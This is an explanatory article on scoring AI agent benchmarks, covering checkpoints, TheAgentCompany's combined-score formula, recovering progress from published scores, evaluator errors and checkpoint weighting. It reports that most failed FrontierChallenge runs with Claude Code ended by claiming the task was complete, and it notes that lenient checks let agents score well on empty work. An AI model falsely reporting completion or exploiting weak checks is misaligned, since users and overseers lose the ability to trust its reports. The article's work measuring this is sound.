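# Scoring AI agents on partial progress and full task completion

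## Why agent benchmarks count both progress and completion

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions toward a goal, observes the results, and uses them to choose its next action. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines agents in roughly this way. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software called a harness or scaffold that lets the model open web pages, run code, edit files or send messages. An agent's score measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states this in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

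An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Each task has an instruction, a starting environment (files, accounts, websites) and criteria for success. The agent works on its own, sometimes for hundreds of steps, and a grader then inspects the result. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also advises against grading the exact sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

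### How a grader checks an agent's work

For a short task, one test at the end may be enough. Benchmarks usually divide longer tasks into checkpoints. A checkpoint is a condition, fixed in advance and worth a set number of points, that a grader checks during or after the agent's run. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) includes a simple four-point task. The agent earns one point for reading a client's assets and liabilities from a shared drive, one for computing the correct totals, and two for saving a one-line file, in an exact format, in the client's folder. The grader recomputes the figure from the inputs and rejects a file with any extra text.

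*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 106 tasks in real business software, uses three kinds of check. In a state check, a program looks for a fact in the environment, such as a database record. A content check compares a document with structural rules or expected strings. For open-ended output, such as a report, a second language model judges the quality. Programs take little compute and give reproducible results, but they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Judging models are more flexible and less consistent, though they can be accurate when the criterion is narrow. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, the judging model agreed with expert labels on 98.5% of 747 yes-or-no grades.

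Many benchmarks use both programs and judging models to score tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) has 108 desktop-computer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each. Programs score most of the checkpoints. Judging models decide 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score on any one task.

### Progress, completion and the combined score

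Suppose an agent must summarise last month's sales and send the summary to a manager. The task has four checkpoints worth ten points, and the agent fails to send the summary.

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the correct sales file | 1 | 1 |
| Computes the correct total | 2 | 2 |
| Saves a summary in the requested format | 3 | 3 |
| Sends the summary to the manager | 4 | 0 |

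The **progress fraction**, P, is the points earned divided by the points available. Here P = 6/10 = 0.6. For a whole benchmark, P is the mean of this fraction over all tasks.

The **completion rate**, F, is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. For a single task, F is either 1 or 0, and here it is 0.

The **completion weight**, w, is the share of the combined score that an agent earns only by fully completing the task. The benchmark's designers choose w, and an agent's runs do not affect it. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of office work, sets w = 0.5.

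The **combined score**, S, joins the other three:

S = (1 − w) × P + w × F

With w = 0.5, the forgetful agent scores S = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. If it had sent the message, it would have scored 1. The four extra points account for 0.2 of the 0.7 difference, and the **completion bonus** accounts for 0.5. The completion bonus is the part of the score, equal to w, that an agent earns only when every checkpoint passes.

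S equals the partial-credit score P when w is 0 and the pass/fail score F when w is 1. Values of w between 0 and 1 combine the two.

These measures have no standard names. The completion rate is also called the resolved score, strict pass rate, binary completion or Pass@1, and the progress fraction is also called the checkpoint score, partial score or mean reward. Definitions also differ, since some graders give partial credit for a checkpoint and some count a task as complete at slightly below full marks.

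### The case against pass/fail scoring

The original OSWorld, whose tasks took a person about two minutes, scored each task as passed or failed. *OSWORLD 2.0* stopped relying on pass/fail scoring alone because it was "too coarse" for long work, giving the same score to an agent that made no meaningful progress and one that did most of the subtasks but missed a final verification step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks in a two-hour task is meaningfully better than one that completes a single subtask, though both get zero under pass/fail scoring. Anthropic likewise says results should show how far an agent got, for example when a customer-support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund.

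Counting partial progress matters more when tasks are hard. The completion rate separates good agents from poor ones if they finish half the tasks, but separates them very little if they finish almost none. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, most of them needing tens of minutes to hours. Of the 782 runs, 50 earned at least 95% of the available reward, which counted as a pass, and 241 earned less than 5%. The other 491 runs, or 62.8%, fell in between, and pass/fail scoring would have recorded all of them as failures. When a pass required full marks, ten of the 17 models had no passes.

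One of those ten, Kimi K2.6, passed no task even at the 95% threshold, yet five of its runs earned between 75% and 95% of the reward, and the best reached 94%. On a pass/fail leaderboard, it would tie with a model that had made no progress. However, the 62.8% figure covers everything from slight progress to near misses, and more than half of those 491 runs earned less than half the reward.

Agents can also differ in how much of a task they complete in the runs they fail. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks built around the stages of research work, examined runs with a pass/fail score of zero. On average, these runs passed between 52% and 66% of their test cases, depending on the agent, with Claude Opus 4.7 near the top of that range and Kimi K2.6 near the bottom. Developers often need this information to decide whether an agent is improving, but they can't get it from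 pass/fail scores alone.

### The case for pass/fail scoring

Defenders of pass/fail scoring argue that work missing a required element is incomplete. In *APEX-Agents*, the experts who wrote the grading criteria included only elements that the finished work must have, so Vidgen and colleagues rank agents by full completion. They add that the resulting score has a clear interpretation as the probability that an agent will meet every criterion on one attempt at a randomly chosen task.

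The progress fraction is harder to interpret. A P of 0.6 on a ten-task benchmark could come from an agent that finished six tasks and never started the other four, or from one that did 60% of every task and finished none. An employer would probably want the first agent and might have no use for the second.

*FrontierChallenge* (2026) found real results close to the second pattern. Each of its 97 tasks is a scientific workflow that requires a set of deliverables, such as code, tables, figures and a report, that must agree with one another. The highest average score of any configuration (a model paired with a harness) was 87.9 out of 100, but no configuration completed more than 20 tasks. In the group covering electrochemistry and environmental work, the highest average score was 94.9, but no configuration completed a task. That group has only six tasks, so the zero on its own is weak evidence.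 The results were nearly the same in analytical chemistry, which has 23 tasks. The highest average score there was 87.6, and no configuration completed more than one task (4%).

The gap between progress and completion is just as clear when agents make less progress. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9 out of 100, but completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%). A reader who saw only the checkpoint score might think the agent could take over about two-fifths of the work.

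*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) lists ways in which a locally correct answer can still be unusable: a required file is missing, another program cannot read the output, or nobody can trace a claim to its evidence. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out that when items are averaged, a high partial-credit score can hide one fatal violation among many satisfied items. In the invented sales task, for example, the agent earned 60% of the points even though the manager received nothing.

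There is also evidence that good intermediate work does not reliably lead to a good final result. *DeliverBench* (2026) scored seven agent systems on 11 professional projects, grading both the intermediate pieces of work and the final package. The final package scored lower in 69 of the 77 pairings of system and project. On a financial due-diligence project, Claude averaged 88.4 on the pieces and 54.6 on the package. The two scores are for different objects, so the gap is not an exact measure of lost work, but it is a reason not to treat a high average on the pieces as a sign that the result is ready to hand over.

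Much of the disagreement is about what a half-finished task is worth to the person who set it. If a colleague will check the work and finish it, a correct total and a well-formatted summary save time. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that some incomplete outputs are partially useful, and they publish the mean share of criteria met (39.5% for their best agent) alongside the completion rate (24.0%). If nobody checks the work before it takes effect, an omission can make the whole run worthless. Users also cannot count on the agent to point out what is missing. In *FrontierChallenge*, 75.5% of the unsuccessful runs with Claude Code, a widely used harness, ended with a claim that the task was complete.

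A full-completion score can be no better than the list of checkpoints behind it. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* compared whether runs satisfied every item on its checklists with whether they officially passed the same tasks. The two results agreed in only 66.4% of 4,455 runs. In Sun's data, 113 of 2,348 results that met every functional requirement still failed a stricter review, for reasons such as unverifiable citations. A designer who gives completion a large weight therefore needs to be fairly sure that the checkpoints cover what the user needs.

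### From two numbers to one

Many benchmarks now publish both numbers. *ClawForge* (2026), a system that generates tasks for command-line agents, explains that strict accuracy rewards finishing the whole workflow, while partial credit separates near misses from early breakdowns. *OSWORLD 2.0* and *FrontierChallenge* also report both but name completion as their primary measure. Reporting the scores separately means benchmark designers don't have to decide how much a half-finished task is worth. Anyone who needs a single ranking still has to decide, and a combined score puts that decision into a formula that others can inspect. The weighted sum S is one such formula; others zero or limit a task's score when an essential requirement fails.

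TheAgentCompany is the best-known benchmark to use the weighted sum. It simulates a small software company and sets agents 175 tasks in areas such as software engineering, project management, finance and human resources. Xu and colleagues released it in December 2024 and presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Agents use a browser, a code editor, a command line and the company's internal sites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the coworkers, whom the agent must sometimes message for information missing from the instruction. Short programs check most checkpoints, and a language model judges the less structured ones. The benchmark reports both the completion rate and the combined score S. It calls S the "partial completion score", which is slightly misleading because half of S depends on full completion.

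Anyone who designs such a formula or judges a score it produces needs answers to several more questions. How do passed checkpoints become a published score? How many points should an easy first step earn compared with a hard last one, and when should a single failure cancel the points earned elsewhere? Can an agent score well by collecting early points and never finishing? At what completion weight do two models swap ranks? If developers train or select agents on the combined score, what kind of agent do they get?

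## Computing a score with TheAgentCompany's formula

TheAgentCompany scores each task separately and averages the scores over its 175 tasks. For one task, the calculation has five steps.

1. While writing the task, its author lists the checkpoints and gives each one a number of points according to its importance.
2. When the agent has finished, an evaluator (the grading program) decides how many of each checkpoint's points the agent earned.
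3. The points earned add up to the Result, and the points available add up to the Total. Result/Total is the progress fraction, P.
4. The completion indicator, S_full, is F for a single task, so it is either 1 or 0.
5. The combined score is S = 0.5 × Result/Total + 0.5 × S_full.

Evaluators check the agent's files, the company's internal sites, the chat history and the log of the agent's actions. In 51 of the 175 tasks (29%), a language model helps with the grading, but only as a fallback after a program has searched for expected keywords. Xu and colleagues use the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge for every agent they test. They also record the number of model calls and the cost of each run, but neither affects S.

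TheAgentCompany justifies the second half of the formula on the grounds that a score should reward partial work while "strongly incentivizing full task completion". This supports having a completion bonus, but not setting it at 0.5 in particular.

### The sprint-management example

Xu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a project-management task. The agent has to close a sprint (a short, fixed period of planned software work) for a project called RisingWave.

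| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Moves unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notifies the people assigned to those issues | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the code repository and runs a code-coverage script | 2 | 1 |
| Writes a summary report and shares it | 2 | 0 |
| Revises the report after the project manager's feedback | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** |

The progress fraction is 4/8 = 0.5. The agent missed some checkpoints, so S_full is 0, and the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

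The agent earned one of the third checkpoint's two points because it copied the repository but failed to run the script. A checkpoint in TheAgentCompany can therefore give partial credit, but completion still requires all the points. *Summarise results*, the documentation of the scoring script from All Hands AI, the company behind the OpenHands agent harness, gives the formula as (result / total) × 0.5 + (result // total) × 0.5. The double slash is integer division, which drops the fraction, so 8 // 8 is 1 but 7 // 8 is 0. For each task, the scoring script reads only the result and the total, not a list of passed checkpoints, and treats the task as complete when the two numbers are equal.

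### How the bonus shapes the scale

An unfinished task has a progress fraction P below 1 and earns no bonus, so its score is P/2, which is always below 0.5. A finished task scores 1. No task can therefore score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

Readers can mistake this gap for an error. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes an adaptation of TheAgentCompany. An early version of its documentation reproduced results from the benchmark's leaderboard, including a database task on which Claude Sonnet 4 earned seven of eight points and scored 0.44. A note beside the figure suggested that the leaderboard might be wrong, because seven out of eight ought to score 0.75 or higher. The score was correct, since 0.5 × 7/8 is 0.4375, which rounds to 0.44.

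The current documentation, from May 2026, lists the original scores for 34 tasks. Five are 1.00 and the other 29 are 0.44 or lower, which is consistent with the formula. Inspect Evals reports progress and completion separately in its own version, and its table lists the original combined scores beside its own progress fractions for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the database task, the original score is 0.44 and the Inspect Evals figure is 0.88. Both correspond to seven-eighths of the task, so the second agent did not do twice as well. In five of the 11 rows where the original run earned partial credit, the second figure is double the first, up to rounding, and the formula accounts for the whole difference.

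Because of the gap, the last missing checkpoint also adds far more to the score than any other. If the agent in the sprint example had run the coverage script, its score would have risen from 0.25 to 0.3125. Also sharing an acceptable report would have raised it to 0.4375. Incorporating the manager's feedback, which is worth one point, would then have raised it to 1.

Passing a checkpoint worth k of a task's T points adds 0.5 × k/T to the score if other checkpoints are still incomplete. If it is the last one remaining, passing it adds 0.5 + 0.5 × k/T, which is 1 + T/k times as much. In an eight-point task, for example, a one-point checkpoint adds 0.0625 if others are incomplete and 0.5625, nine times as much, if it is the last.

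The "last" point is whichever one the agent is missing, regardless of when that step comes in the task. An agent that did everything in the sprint except notify the assignees, which is an early and easy step, would also be one point short, and the notification would be worth 0.5625. Giving a checkpoint one point because it is minor therefore keeps its effect on the score small only for agents that also fail other checkpoints.

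Across a whole benchmark, an agent can get the same score by finishing some tasks or by making partial progress on more of them. If an agent finishes a quarter of the tasks and earns nothing on the rest, P and F are both 0.25, and so is S. An agent that gets exactly halfway through every task has P = 0.5 and F = 0, so it also scores 0.25, despite earning twice as many points. An agent that finishes half the tasks and never starts the others scores 0.5, slightly more than the 0.495 for an agent that does 99% of every task and completes none.

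### Recovering progress from published scores

Papers that use TheAgentCompany usually publish F and S but not P. A reader can work P out. Since the formula is a weighted sum, it holds for averages over tasks as well as for single tasks, and rearranging S = 0.5P + 0.5F gives:

P = 2S − F

Finished tasks contribute full marks to P, which raises it for any agent that completes a lot. To see how far an agent got on the tasks it failed, a reader can take the finished ones out. If u is the mean progress on unfinished tasks, then P = F + (1 − F) × u, so:

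u = (P − F) / (1 − F)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Xu and colleagues' results, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a combined score of 39.3%. Its progress fraction was therefore 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3%. On the tasks it did not finish, it earned an average of (48.3 − 30.3) / 69.7, or about 26%, of the points.

The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The figures for P can be off by up to 0.15 percentage points because Xu and colleagues rounded F and S.

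| Model | Completion rate (F) | Combined score (S) | Progress fraction (P) | Progress on unfinished tasks (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 46.5% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 44.8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 24.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 20.8% | 14% |
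| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.7% | 11.8% | 17.9% | 13% |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini (OWL) | 4.0% | 11.0% | 18.0% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 10% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 10% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.1% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 6% |

All the models ran in OpenHands except the pair marked OWL, a harness in which several agents divide the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in a newer version of OpenHands than the others, so part of their lead may come from the newer software. Xu and colleagues' main table lists a combined score of 11.3% for OWL, but this report uses 11.0%, the average of their results by job type.

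The three leading models made almost the same progress on the tasks they failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead because it finished more tasks. But u covers a different set of tasks for each model, so similar values don't mean that the three are equally good at partial work. If an agent finishes more of the easy tasks, the tasks it fails are harder on average, which lowers its u.

The combined score S also depends mostly on finished tasks for a strong agent and mostly on partial credit for a weak one, even though the weights are the same. Each finished task adds a full point to the sum used to compute S, so F is the part of S that comes from finished tasks, and S − F is the part that comes from unfinished ones. Finished tasks supply 30.3 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 39.3 percentage points, or 77%, compared with about 27% of Qwen 2 72B's score.

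The same arithmetic works within a category of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about the same share of software-engineering tasks (37.7%) as project-management tasks (39.3%). Its combined scores were 45.1% and 52.6%, so it earned about 24% of the points on the software tasks it failed and about 44% on the failed management tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of the 12 finance tasks, but its combined score of 18.9% implies it earned 38% of the points.

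An independent run gives a rough check on the method. GPT-4o's published results on the finance tasks are F = 0 and S = 7.4%, so P should be 14.7%. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, ran GPT-4o on 12 of TheAgentCompany's finance tasks for comparison with a new suite. The agent completed none of them and earned 8 of 54 points, or 14.8%. Milsom pooled the points instead of averaging the task scores, so the two figures need not match exactly.

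#### Averages hide near misses

The value of u is an average, so it doesn't show how the points are spread across tasks. Inspect Evals lists 34 original scores, all from one run with Claude Sonnet 4. The agent finished five of these tasks and earned an average of about 16% of the points on the other 29. It earned nothing on 18 of those 29 and averaged about 43% on the remaining 11. An agent that made a small start on all 29 could have the same 16% average, but a developer would respond to the two cases quite differently. A reader needs the scores for individual tasks to find near misses.

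#### Later results

These results are historical, since the newest model in Xu and colleagues' table dates from 2025. Soni, Li and colleagues reran the benchmark in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), using OpenHands-Versa, a version of OpenHands that can also see web pages as images and search the web. With Claude Sonnet 4, it completed 33.1% of the tasks and had a combined score of 43.2%, which gives P = 53.2% and u = 30%. The project's leaderboard includes a June 2025 run of OpenHands-Versa with Claude Sonnet 4. That model was no longer available by May 2026, when Inspect Evals published its adaptation of the benchmark.

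Soni and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both harnesses, which isolates the effect of the new harness. The completion rate rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, or from 46 tasks to 54, and the combined score rose from 36.4% to 40.2%. Progress on unfinished tasks stayed at about 27%. Most of the improvement in the combined score came from finishing more tasks, which S alone does not show.

In October 2025, *Learning on the Job* reported another record, by a margin it described as significant. Its agent writes down what it learns as it works through tasks, and it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than those at the top of the table.

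#### Checking which formula a paper used

The recovery formula, P = 2S − F, works only on scores that include the bonus, and scores with the same name can differ in whether they include it. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, also reports a "partial completion score", but this is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met, with no bonus. An agent that met seven of eight requirements would score 0.875, whereas TheAgentCompany's formula gives 0.4375 for seven of eight equal points. Applying the recovery formula to the *WebArena-Pro* figures would therefore give meaningless results.

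A score does not follow TheAgentCompany's formula if any unfinished task scores 0.5 or more. If only averages are available, the formula requires 2S − F to lie between F and 100%. A result outside this range rules the formula out, but a result within it does not prove that the paper used the formula.

### The cost of a faulty checker

So far the calculation has assumed that evaluators are always right. When one wrongly fails a correct step, the bonus magnifies the mistake. Suppose an agent perfectly completes a task with five equal checkpoints, but an evaluator wrongly fails one of them. The progress fraction falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the combined score falls from 1 to 0.4 because the agent also loses the bonus.

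A perfect run is more likely to lose its bonus to an evaluator error when the task has more checkpoints. If each evaluator wrongly fails a correct step with probability e, and the errors are independent, a perfect run on a task with n checkpoints keeps its bonus with probability (1 − e)^n. The table below shows the effect of a 2% error rate when checkpoints have equal value.

| Checkpoints | Chance that a perfect run loses the bonus | Average progress fraction | Average combined score |
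|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 27 | 42% | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The last row uses the average number of checkpoints per task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. With that many checkpoints, a perfect agent would appear to fail more than two-fifths of its tasks, though its progress fraction would barely fall. To keep the share of tasks wrongly marked as failed to about 5%, a designer would need an error rate per checkpoint of about 1% with five checkpoints and about 0.2% with 27.

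The 2% rate is illustrative but not far-fetched. In *APEX-Agents*, the judging model's grades differed from experts' grades in 1.5% of cases, counting both wrong passes and wrong failures. The assumption that errors are independent is weaker. One misplaced file may cause several checks to fail together, and when errors cluster, they affect fewer runs. With 27 checks, the share of perfect runs that lose the bonus could range from 2%, if all the checks always failed together, to 54%, if no two ever did.

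Many evaluator errors are systematic. An evaluator that rejects a valid date format will reject it every time, so repeating the run does not average out the error. The error lowers the scores of agents that tend to use that format, which can look like a difference in ability.

False failures also distort the recovered figures. With 27 checkpoints and a 2% error rate, the perfect agent would have P = 98%, F = 58% and u = 95%. We would expect the same figures from an agent that keeps forgetting one small step. When progress on unfinished tasks is very high, it is worth reading some of the failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

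#### How reliable TheAgentCompany's evaluators are

Xu and colleagues had three to five contributors review and test the evaluators that use a language model, and they required every task's author to show by screenshot that a successful run could earn full marks. They conclude that concerns about language models as judges "should be dismissed".

The precautions don't fully support that conclusion. The screenshot rule shows that at least one correct solution passes, but not that every correct solution does. The problem is also not limited to language models. According to Inspect Evals, many of the original scorers have faults. Some compare strings and reject correct answers over minor formatting differences, and others require results that the instructions didn't specify.

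Milsom also found that exact string comparisons caused false failures. In the wealth-management suite, evaluators strip out currency symbols and commas, allow small numerical tolerances, and ignore row order unless the task specifies it. Milsom also found false passes, where some of TheAgentCompany's evaluators gave credit because a file existed or a keyword appeared in the log, without checking that the work was right. A false pass can distort a score as much as a false failure, because a false pass on the last missing checkpoint adds the whole bonus.

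Neither source measured how often these errors occur. GPT-4o completed two of Milsom's own 12 tasks and earned 49% of the points, much better than it did on the original 12. Milsom attributes the improvement to better checkpoints and evaluators, but the tasks changed too, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Grading the same runs with both the old and new evaluators would be a cleaner test.

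### Full credit when the final result is correct

TheAgentCompany describes a rule meant to limit this damage. If an agent produces a correct result but is denied credit because an evaluator misjudged an intermediate step, the framework overrides the score and grants full credit. In the example with five checkpoints and one misfire, this would restore the score from 0.4 to 1.

A program can't directly detect another program's mistake, so it has to rely on some observable sign. Milsom's suite uses the final checkpoint. Milsom took over TheAgentCompany's general scoring code, including a file called scoring.py that contains several scoring strategies, and used one named bonus_for_completing_final. If the finished work passes the final checkpoint, this strategy also credits earlier checkpoints whose evidence is missing. Milsom calls this "make-good" credit.

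The year-end tax summary in Milsom's suite shows why such a rule is useful. The task has four one-point checks:

- the log shows that the agent opened the client's income, gains and dividends files;
- the totals match a fresh calculation from those files;
- the report is in the right folder;
- the report has exactly the required columns and number format.

Suppose the agent reads the three files in a way that leaves no recognisable trace in the log. The first check fails, even though the agent could hardly have got the totals right without reading the files. The agent would score 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 under TheAgentCompany's formula, and 1 with make-good credit.

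Xu and colleagues describe full credit for the whole task, while Milsom's strategy mainly restores credit for the first checkpoint, which usually covers access to the inputs. If errors were spread evenly over 27 checkpoints, restoring only the first would lower the chance that a perfect run loses the bonus only from 42% to 41%. Giving full credit whenever the final check passes would lower it to 2%, because a perfect run would then lose the bonus only if the final check itself were wrong. Milsom's narrower rule makes sense if errors are concentrated in the first check. That is plausible in this suite, where the access check often depends on traces in the log and the later checks mostly inspect the finished work.

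Both kinds of credit count toward both halves of the score. All Hands AI's script uses only the points earned and the points available, so an override has to raise the points earned before the script can count the task as complete. A progress fraction calculated from published scores therefore includes any points an override added, and may be slightly higher than the progress the evaluators detected.

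The wider rule is also riskier. It is sound only if an agent must do the earlier steps properly to get the final result right. A tax total meets this condition reasonably well, but the sprint task does not. Its last checkpoint concerns feedback on a report, so an agent could revise the report perfectly and receive full credit without moving any issues or notifying anyone.

The rule also makes the entire score depend on one evaluator. If the final check is lenient, such as one that accepts any file with the right name, an agent can get full marks for an empty document. A designer who wants an override should first write a strict check of the finished work, then apply the override only to earlier checkpoints that the finished work proves were completed. Checkpoints with separate effects, such as a message sent or a record updated, need to pass on their own.

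## Assigning points to checkpoints of unequal difficulty

A task's author has to decide how many points each checkpoint is worth before applying any scoring formula. This decision affects only runs that pass some checkpoints but not all, and it can change their scores a lot. A run that passes every checkpoint has a progress fraction of 1, and a run that passes none has 0, however the author divides the points.

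The table shows how three schemes divide the points among the checkpoints of the earlier invented sales task, in which the agent prepares a summary but never sends it. The pass rates are made up, and the last column uses a formula explained later in this section.

| Checkpoint | Equal points | Points by importance | Attempts that pass | Points by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the correct sales file | 25% | 10% | 98% | 11% |
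| Computes the correct total | 25% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Saves a summary in the requested format | 25% | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| Sends the summary to the manager | 25% | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| **Progress fraction without sending** | **0.75** | **0.60** | | **0.82** |

The agent did the same work in all three cases. Sending a message is easy for most agents but matters a great deal to the manager, so an agent loses 40% of the points for omitting it under one scheme and 18% under another.

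### Equal points

Giving every checkpoint equal points requires no judgement about importance, and anyone can recompute the score from a list of passes. The score also has a clear meaning when the checkpoints form a chain. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a benchmark for search agents that face ambiguous questions, divides each question into a sequence of checkpoints, and the agent must answer each one correctly to reach the next. The score is the fraction of checkpoints passed, so 0.6 on a five-checkpoint question means that the agent passed the first three. The benchmark then averages the scores over questions, so a question with many checkpoints counts no more than one with few.

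The steps in most office tasks differ, so giving each one equal points values a trivial step as much as an essential one. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, illustrate this with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other is wrong but scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and these two minor criteria are worth more points together than the essential one. The example concerns written answers, but the arithmetic is the same for agents.

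### Splitting a step raises its share

If all checkpoints are worth equal points, a step's value also depends on how many checkpoints the task author divides it into. Suppose that in the sales task, the author splits "opens the correct sales file" into three checkpoints: opens the shared drive, finds the sales folder, and opens the file. The task now has six checkpoints instead of four, and getting to the file is worth half the points instead of a quarter.

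| Agent's work | Four checkpoints | Six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file and stops | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Does everything except send the summary | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

If all checkpoints are worth the same number of points, splitting one of n checkpoints into m raises its share of the total from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1). Authors can do this without noticing, because the steps that are easiest to divide often leave clear traces, such as opening a page or copying a file.

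Splitting a step into smaller checkpoints helps developers see which part caused trouble. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* has three to five small checks per task for this reason. A task author can keep that detail without changing the score by dividing the original step's points among its parts. Each of the three file-opening checkpoints would then be worth a twelfth of the task, and an agent that opened the file and stopped would still score 0.25.

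*PentestJudge* (2025), which grades AI agents on penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), arranges checkpoints in a tree and scores each branch as the weighted average of the items below it. Adding items to a branch therefore changes each item's share of the branch but not the branch's share of the total. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed category weights for a similar reason. Its 129 criteria fall into 12 categories, and between 105 and 126 apply to any one task. Each category has the same weight in every task, so formatting doesn't count for more in a task with more formatting criteria.

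Overlap between checkpoints has the same effect as splitting but is harder to see. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, a single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria and scores higher than a more informative answer. Correlations between checkpoints can help find such cases. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 among five criteria over 210 attempts, which suggests that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities. A high correlation is a reason to inspect two checkpoints, but not to delete one. In the same data, each of the five criteria still added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work.

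### Points by judged importance

TheAgentCompany's task authors assigned points by importance. Xu and colleagues report that someone who had not written any of the tasks then checked every assignment for consistency across tasks and for a reasonable match between points and importance within each task.

The score depends more on how a checkpoint's points compare with others in the same task than with those in other tasks. The progress fraction divides by the points available, so doubling every value in a task doesn't change the score, and a two-point checkpoint is worth a quarter of an eight-point task but half of a four-point one. An outside reader can catch an author who has overvalued a favourite step, but one reader's agreement is weak evidence that the people who need the work would rank the steps the same way.

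A scale with written definitions makes judgements easier to compare. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives three points to a criterion without which a response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", two to a key feature that is not absolutely essential, and one to a "nice-to-have" detail. *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, lets experts choose any whole number from −10 to 10 except zero. An independent expert then marks whether they agree or disagree with each criterion. The wider range can express finer differences, but two experts are less likely to choose the same number.

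#### Comparing checkpoints in pairs

People and language models often find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to put a number on each, so Yang and colleagues compute weights from pairwise comparisons. For every pair of criteria, a language model decides which is more important for the request, or that neither is. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The method records a fixed ratio in favour of the preferred criterion, or a ratio of 1 if there is no clear preference. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a standard way to find the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons.

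Suppose the fixed ratio is 2 and the model ranks sending the summary above computing the total, and both above opening the file. The weights are then about 49%, 31% and 20%, in that order. If the model's comparisons are circular, no weights can reproduce them. The method measures the inconsistency, prompts the model to revise its comparisons, and keeps the new ones only if they are more consistent.

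On six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred answer from a pair more often than equal weights did. The benchmarks all use written answers, so the result may not carry over to agents' work. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 90 for ten checkpoints to 702 for 27 when each pair of checkpoints is judged in both orders. An advantage of the weights is that they depend only on the request and the criteria, so testing a new agent can't change them.

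#### Testing the weights

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) argues that weights are a claim about importance, which a designer can test against the opinions of an expert panel. It proposes three measures:

- the rank correlation between the weights and the panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion is;
- the share of all points that goes to the criteria the panel considers essential;
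- the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion.

If every weight is positive, the last measure is 1 minus the smallest share of points held by any essential checkpoint. Suppose a panel considers two checkpoints in the sales task essential: computing the total (20% of the points) and sending the summary (40%). An agent could then send the manager a wrong total and still earn 80% of the points. In TheAgentCompany's sprint task, notifying the people assigned to unfinished issues is worth one of the eight points. If a panel considered that checkpoint essential, an agent could skip it and still earn 87.5%.

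The completion bonus hides this problem in the combined score, but not when a reader compares two unfinished runs, because their scores depend only on the points.

### Larger weights for safety-critical checks

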